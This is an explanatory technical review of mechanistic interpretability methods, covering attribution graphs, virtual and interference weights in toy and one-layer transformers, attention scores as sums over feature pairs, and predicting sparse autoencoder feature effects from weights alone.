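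These graphs are still large, so an algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of 500, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the remaining graph has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general. The other starts at Michael Jordan's name and raises the score of "basketball" while lowering that of "football".

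An explanation that holds for one prompt is difficult to extend to others. Researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with "during", and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, because each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts. Graphs of the twelve prompts would therefore explain the same word with different features.

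Dropping inactive features also hides some of the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. When the model does answer, the suppressed features are missing from the graph because they are inactive, even though their inactivity is part of why it answers.

### Does the replacement behave like the model?

Replacing the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of the test prompts. The team selected only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure excludes the easiest predictions as well as the model's errors.

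The attribution graphs use a corrected version, which adds the reconstruction errors for the prompt back in as constants, so its output matches the real model's by construction. A better test is to change a feature and compare the effects in the corrected version and the real model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

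On 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Some of this agreement is automatic, because with attention frozen, a direct connection in the graph is a dot product between two known directions, and an experiment will almost always confirm it. The informative cases are indirect effects, in which feature A changes feature B and B then changes feature C.

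### Averaging over many prompts

To get a description that holds more widely, one can average the contributions in many graphs. Ameisen and colleagues define the expected residual attribution (ERA) of a connection from feature *i* to feature *j* as its average direct contribution over a large sample of tokens, counting only tokens where *j* is active. If *V*ᵢⱼ is the virtual weight,

$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = V_{ij} \times \text{average of } \big( f_i \text{ if } f_j > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 \big).$$

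A virtual weight of 4 between features that are never active together gets a score of 0. A virtual weight of 0.5 gets a score of 0.5 × 3 × 0.02 = 0.03 if the two features are active together on 2% of tokens and the first has strength 3 on those tokens.

Weak activations often have unclear meanings, so a second version gives more weight to tokens where the target is strong:

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij} \times \frac{\text{average of } f_i f_j}{\text{average of } f_j}.$$

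Ranking the connections of the games feature by this score removed many unrelated features and kept the most sensible ones. But many extremely small virtual weights also got high scores because their features occur together so often, which makes the ranking depend more on the text than on the network.

Both scores also miss suppression. If feature *i* reliably switches off feature *j*, the two are never active together, so the connection scores zero.

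Researchers can also restrict the analysis to a narrow task. The team took 10,000 prompts for the sum of two numbers below 100 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For instance, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 promotes features for sums ending in 5. These connections hold across thousands of prompts, but only for addition.

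### A toy model with a known answer

In a language model, nobody has a list of the real connections to check against. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a preliminary note from July 2025, therefore used a small network where the right answer is known. It squeezes 100 features, each present 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T} W x + b).$$

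The matrix *W*ᵀ*W* contains 10,000 virtual weights, one from each input feature to each output feature. A perfect network would need only the 100 weights that connect a feature to itself; the other 9,900 are interference weights. When the team trained a second network from a different random start, the 100 weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first network.

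The note gives two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the difference between the virtual weights and the ideal weights, which a network with enough room for every feature would have. In the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it on its own lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The −0.5 in the recipe example is interference by both definitions, but the two can give different results. A real connection of 0.8 that ideally would be 1 contains −0.2 of interference by the first definition and none by the second.

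Olah and colleagues also built a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of real connections. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would remove real connections and leave some interference.

Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model, so the team compared scores that need less computation, such as the size of the weight and its average contribution. These scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many real weights they found.

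An interference weight is still a real connection in the network, and an unusual input can activate it. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

### Interference in a trained transformer

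*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the second definition to a real language model. The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, trained on English text and computer code. It has no layer normalisation or biases, so multiplying its matrices gives the virtual weights exactly.

One study replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including the paths through attention. This gave 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

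One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE in a capitalised title. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A poor dictionary can't explain this strange weight, because both ends of the connection are vocabulary entries rather than learned features.

To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues give each one two scores. A weight's effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions change without it:

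$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{average of } \text{Var}_p(a).$$

Here *a* lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the variance uses the model's own probabilities *p*. If a weight *w* leads directly to a single output *j*, this simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2 \times \text{average of } s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j),$$

where *s* is the strength of the source. On a token where the source has strength 1, a weight of 2 to an output with probability 0.5 scores 0.5. A weight of 4 to an output with probability 0.0001 scores only about 0.0008, because doubling an almost impossible output's score, or even multiplying its probability several times over, hardly changes the prediction.

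A weight's helpfulness is the average amount by which the loss rises when someone removes it. A negative value means that the weight does harm. For a weight leading directly to output *j*, removal changes the loss on one token by

$$\log\!\big(1 - p_j (1 - e^{-sw})\big) \; + \; sw \;\text{ if } j \text{ is the correct next token.}$$

The first part is negative for any positive weight, since removing the weight frees up probability for other outputs. The second part is the increase in loss from lowering the score of the right answer. For the weight from "IN" to "utions", the second part never applies in the training data, so removing the weight lowers the loss every time.

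Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it is hard to tell whether they help on average. The team measured their effectiveness on about 537 million tokens. This takes much more compute for weights that don't lead directly to an output, so the team estimated effectiveness for random samples of those weights, using a billion tokens.

### What the two scores find

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the weights are sorted by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second, followed by a few other plausible upper-case endings.

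The largest virtual weights are sometimes useful even before sorting by effectiveness. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they point to parts of Chinese characters and are very helpful. Sorting by effectiveness does not always remove the harmful weights. For a feature active at the ends of French words, it moves irrelevant Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights stay near the top among the helpful ones.

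A third feature, active on line breaks in code, shows that a weight can be misleading without being interference. The feature depends on attention to nearby code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that it tracks position. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Spaces and similar tokens receive much the same input from attention as line breaks do, but strong negative weights from those tokens keep the feature off. The effectiveness score correctly ranks these negative weights near the top.

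In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. For each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, so no cut-off separates them cleanly.

### How much can be removed

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The original loss was 3.38.

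| Weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first was much worse at every level. Removing 85% of the connections reduced performance only slightly, but the 50 million weights left were still about 17 times the size of the original network. Performance dropped badly when only 1% of the connections were kept, the level at which the description is roughly as large as the network.

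A better score probably wouldn't change this result much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, but most of those help very little. The top 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. These percentages assume that the effects of removing weights one at a time add up, which may not hold for millions removed together. Even 2.4% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters.

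The per-feature description of this tiny model is therefore longer than the model. It might still be easier to understand, since each entry connects two meaningful features. Turner and colleagues suspect that the description is long because of the choice of features, and that a better set would need far fewer connections for the same computation. For example, connecting every token that ends a word to every token that can start one takes many entries, which two general features could replace.

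Finding better features requires comparing dictionaries by their connections. Standard dictionary training doesn't reward sparse connections between layers. The benchmark *SCALAR* (2025) measures how sparse the connections between sparse autoencoder features are. Two dictionaries with the same reconstruction error could get very different scores, and the one with sparser connections would allow a shorter description of the computation.

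Using effectiveness and helpfulness also brings back the dependence on data that virtual weights were supposed to avoid. A virtual weight comes from the matrices alone, but both scores are averages over the training text. Removing the ineffective weights therefore leaves a description that no longer covers every input, only the kind of text used for scoring.

### Attention as a sum over pairs of features

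Virtual weights say how much one feature adds to another, but attention decides which tokens' information moves at all. Before it moves anything, an attention head gives a score to each pair of tokens. It multiplies the vector at the current token by a query matrix *W*_Q and the vector at an earlier token by a key matrix *W*_K, then takes the dot product. If each vector is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

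$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i^{\text{query}}\, f_j^{\text{key}}\, c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j),$$

plus terms for constant offsets and reconstruction error. The weights fix the coefficients *c*ᵢⱼ, and only the strengths vary with the text.

In the earlier example "The first letter of January is", suppose a feature at "is" that marks a request for a first letter has strength 2, a feature at "January" has strength 1, and their coefficient is 3. Together they add 6 to the score. If either feature is absent, they add nothing, so the two-by-two difference is 6. Every term in the sum is a pure interaction of this kind, so no list of separate feature effects could describe the sum. Unlike the interactions inside an MLP, these have an exact formula.

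Each attention head has a coefficient for every ordered pair of features, so a short description is possible only if most coefficients are negligible.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that these interactions are "quite sparse". To separate what an attention head always does from its response to particular features, Manning-Coe and colleagues subtract the average activation at each position in the text and train the crosscoder on what is left. This splits the attention score into four parts, according to whether the query and the key come from the average or from the features. The average-with-average part shows, for example, whether the head prefers recent tokens. For the feature-with-feature part, they plotted the coefficients between the features active at two positions in an example text, and one pair was much stronger than all the others. This is encouraging, but one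 example is little evidence of how common such sparsity is.

### Adding attention to attribution graphs

Freezing attention makes attribution graphs easy to calculate, but the graphs then leave out why a head attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph showed only that the model copied the name from its earlier occurrence.

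*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by listing the largest feature pairs in each head's score. It also calculates how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, which identifies the heads worth examining.

The second calculation is hard with transcoders because information can pass through a different attention head at each layer, so the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The team therefore used sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. However, the arrows now pass through the MLPs' nonlinear steps, which makes the explanation of those steps more specific to the prompt.

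In the Sally example, the heads match features at the second "Aunt" with features at "Sally" that represent names in general and names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where these heads calculate their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

Another example depends even more clearly on a pair. When asked to answer yes or no, the model says yes if the question is whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no if "red" replaces "yellow". The team found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set that does so when they clash. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the first set and lowers those of the second, while "red" and "banana"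 does the opposite. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the query input of these heads was enough to change the answer to no. The same heads seem to check simple sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

Explaining a head's attention takes more than explaining its individual scores. A further nonlinear step, softmax, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, so the attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 6 gets nearly all the attention if there are only a few others and they score 0, but only about half if one other token also scores 6. The full explanation may therefore involve a feature at a token that got almost no attention. Kamath and colleagues can look up the scores of such tokens, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

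### Predicting a feature's effect without text

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts where it is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) try to predict its effects from the weights alone. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the next token, to find the tokens the feature should promote. They also multiply the encoder direction by the vectors of the input tokens, to find the tokens that should activate it.

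A feature is flagged as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, those tokens have similar vectors, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One flagged feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". On average, 24% to 26% of features in two Gemma 2 models and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B met all three conditions for output tokens. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds, and for the Gemma models they ranged from 50% with looser settings to 10% with stricter ones.

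The share of features that pass also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in early layers passed the test for output tokens, while more than half of those in the last layer did. The test for input tokens showed the opposite pattern. A feature in an early layer acts mostly through later layers, so multiplying its direction by the output matrix misses most of its effect.

To check the predictions, Liu and Deng removed up to 100 flagged features in each of 16 layers across two models. They compared each with an unflagged feature from the same layer that was active at the same token and had a decoder direction of similar length. Removing the flagged feature changed the score of its top predicted token more than removing the matched feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for flagged features and no more than 0.13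 for matched ones.

This shows that the weights contain information about a feature's effect, but the test is easy to pass. Liu and Deng tested each feature only on the prompt where it is most active, so the result doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strengths or among other features. They matched the flagged and comparison features by the length of their directions but not by activation strength, so the flagged feature was at its peak while the comparison feature was merely active. The comparison feature also had no particular reason to affect the token. Because they compared the size of the change but ignored its sign, a feature that lowered the score of a token it should promote would still have counted as a success.

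They used the same approach for attention, with the coefficients *c*ᵢⱼ between features in one layer and the heads in the next. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best-matching key features would receive over 95% of its attention when all the features in the dictionary compete for it. This was true of 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. In at least 93% of pairs, removing the specialist changed the attention of its head more than removing a matched feature did, again on each feature's strongest prompt.

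In the model, the competition is between tokens, each with only a small fraction of the features, and never among all the features. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's larger dictionary, with 32,768 features instead of 16,384, partly explains its lower share. They also apply layer normalisation to each feature separately, although the model applies it to the whole vector. Leaving normalisation out hardly changed the ranking of features, but that doesn't show how close either version is to the model's actual calculation.

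### Reading small networks directly

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) study small networks that compute logical expressions. They work out the computation from the pattern of positive and negative weights, without using a dictionary or running the network on data.

In their account, called feature channel coding, a network computes a feature through a particular set of neurons, its channel, and the inputs that the feature depends on all feed into that set. Suppose inputs A and B each have a weight of 1 to neurons 1, 4 and 7, and each of these neurons has a bias of −1.5. Each neuron is then a soft AND, as described earlier, and the three together compute "A and B". Another channel might use neurons 4, 5 and 9 for "C and D". Neuron 4 then responds to both pairs, and it also gives a false signal when A and C are on. But the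 other neurons in both channels stay off, so the total is only a third of what a true "A and B" would produce, and a later threshold can remove it.

Here the interaction between A and B is the computation, and one can read it from the weights for every possible input. This works because the inputs already have known meanings and the expressions are simple. In a language model, researchers first have to find the features, using dictionaries learned from data.
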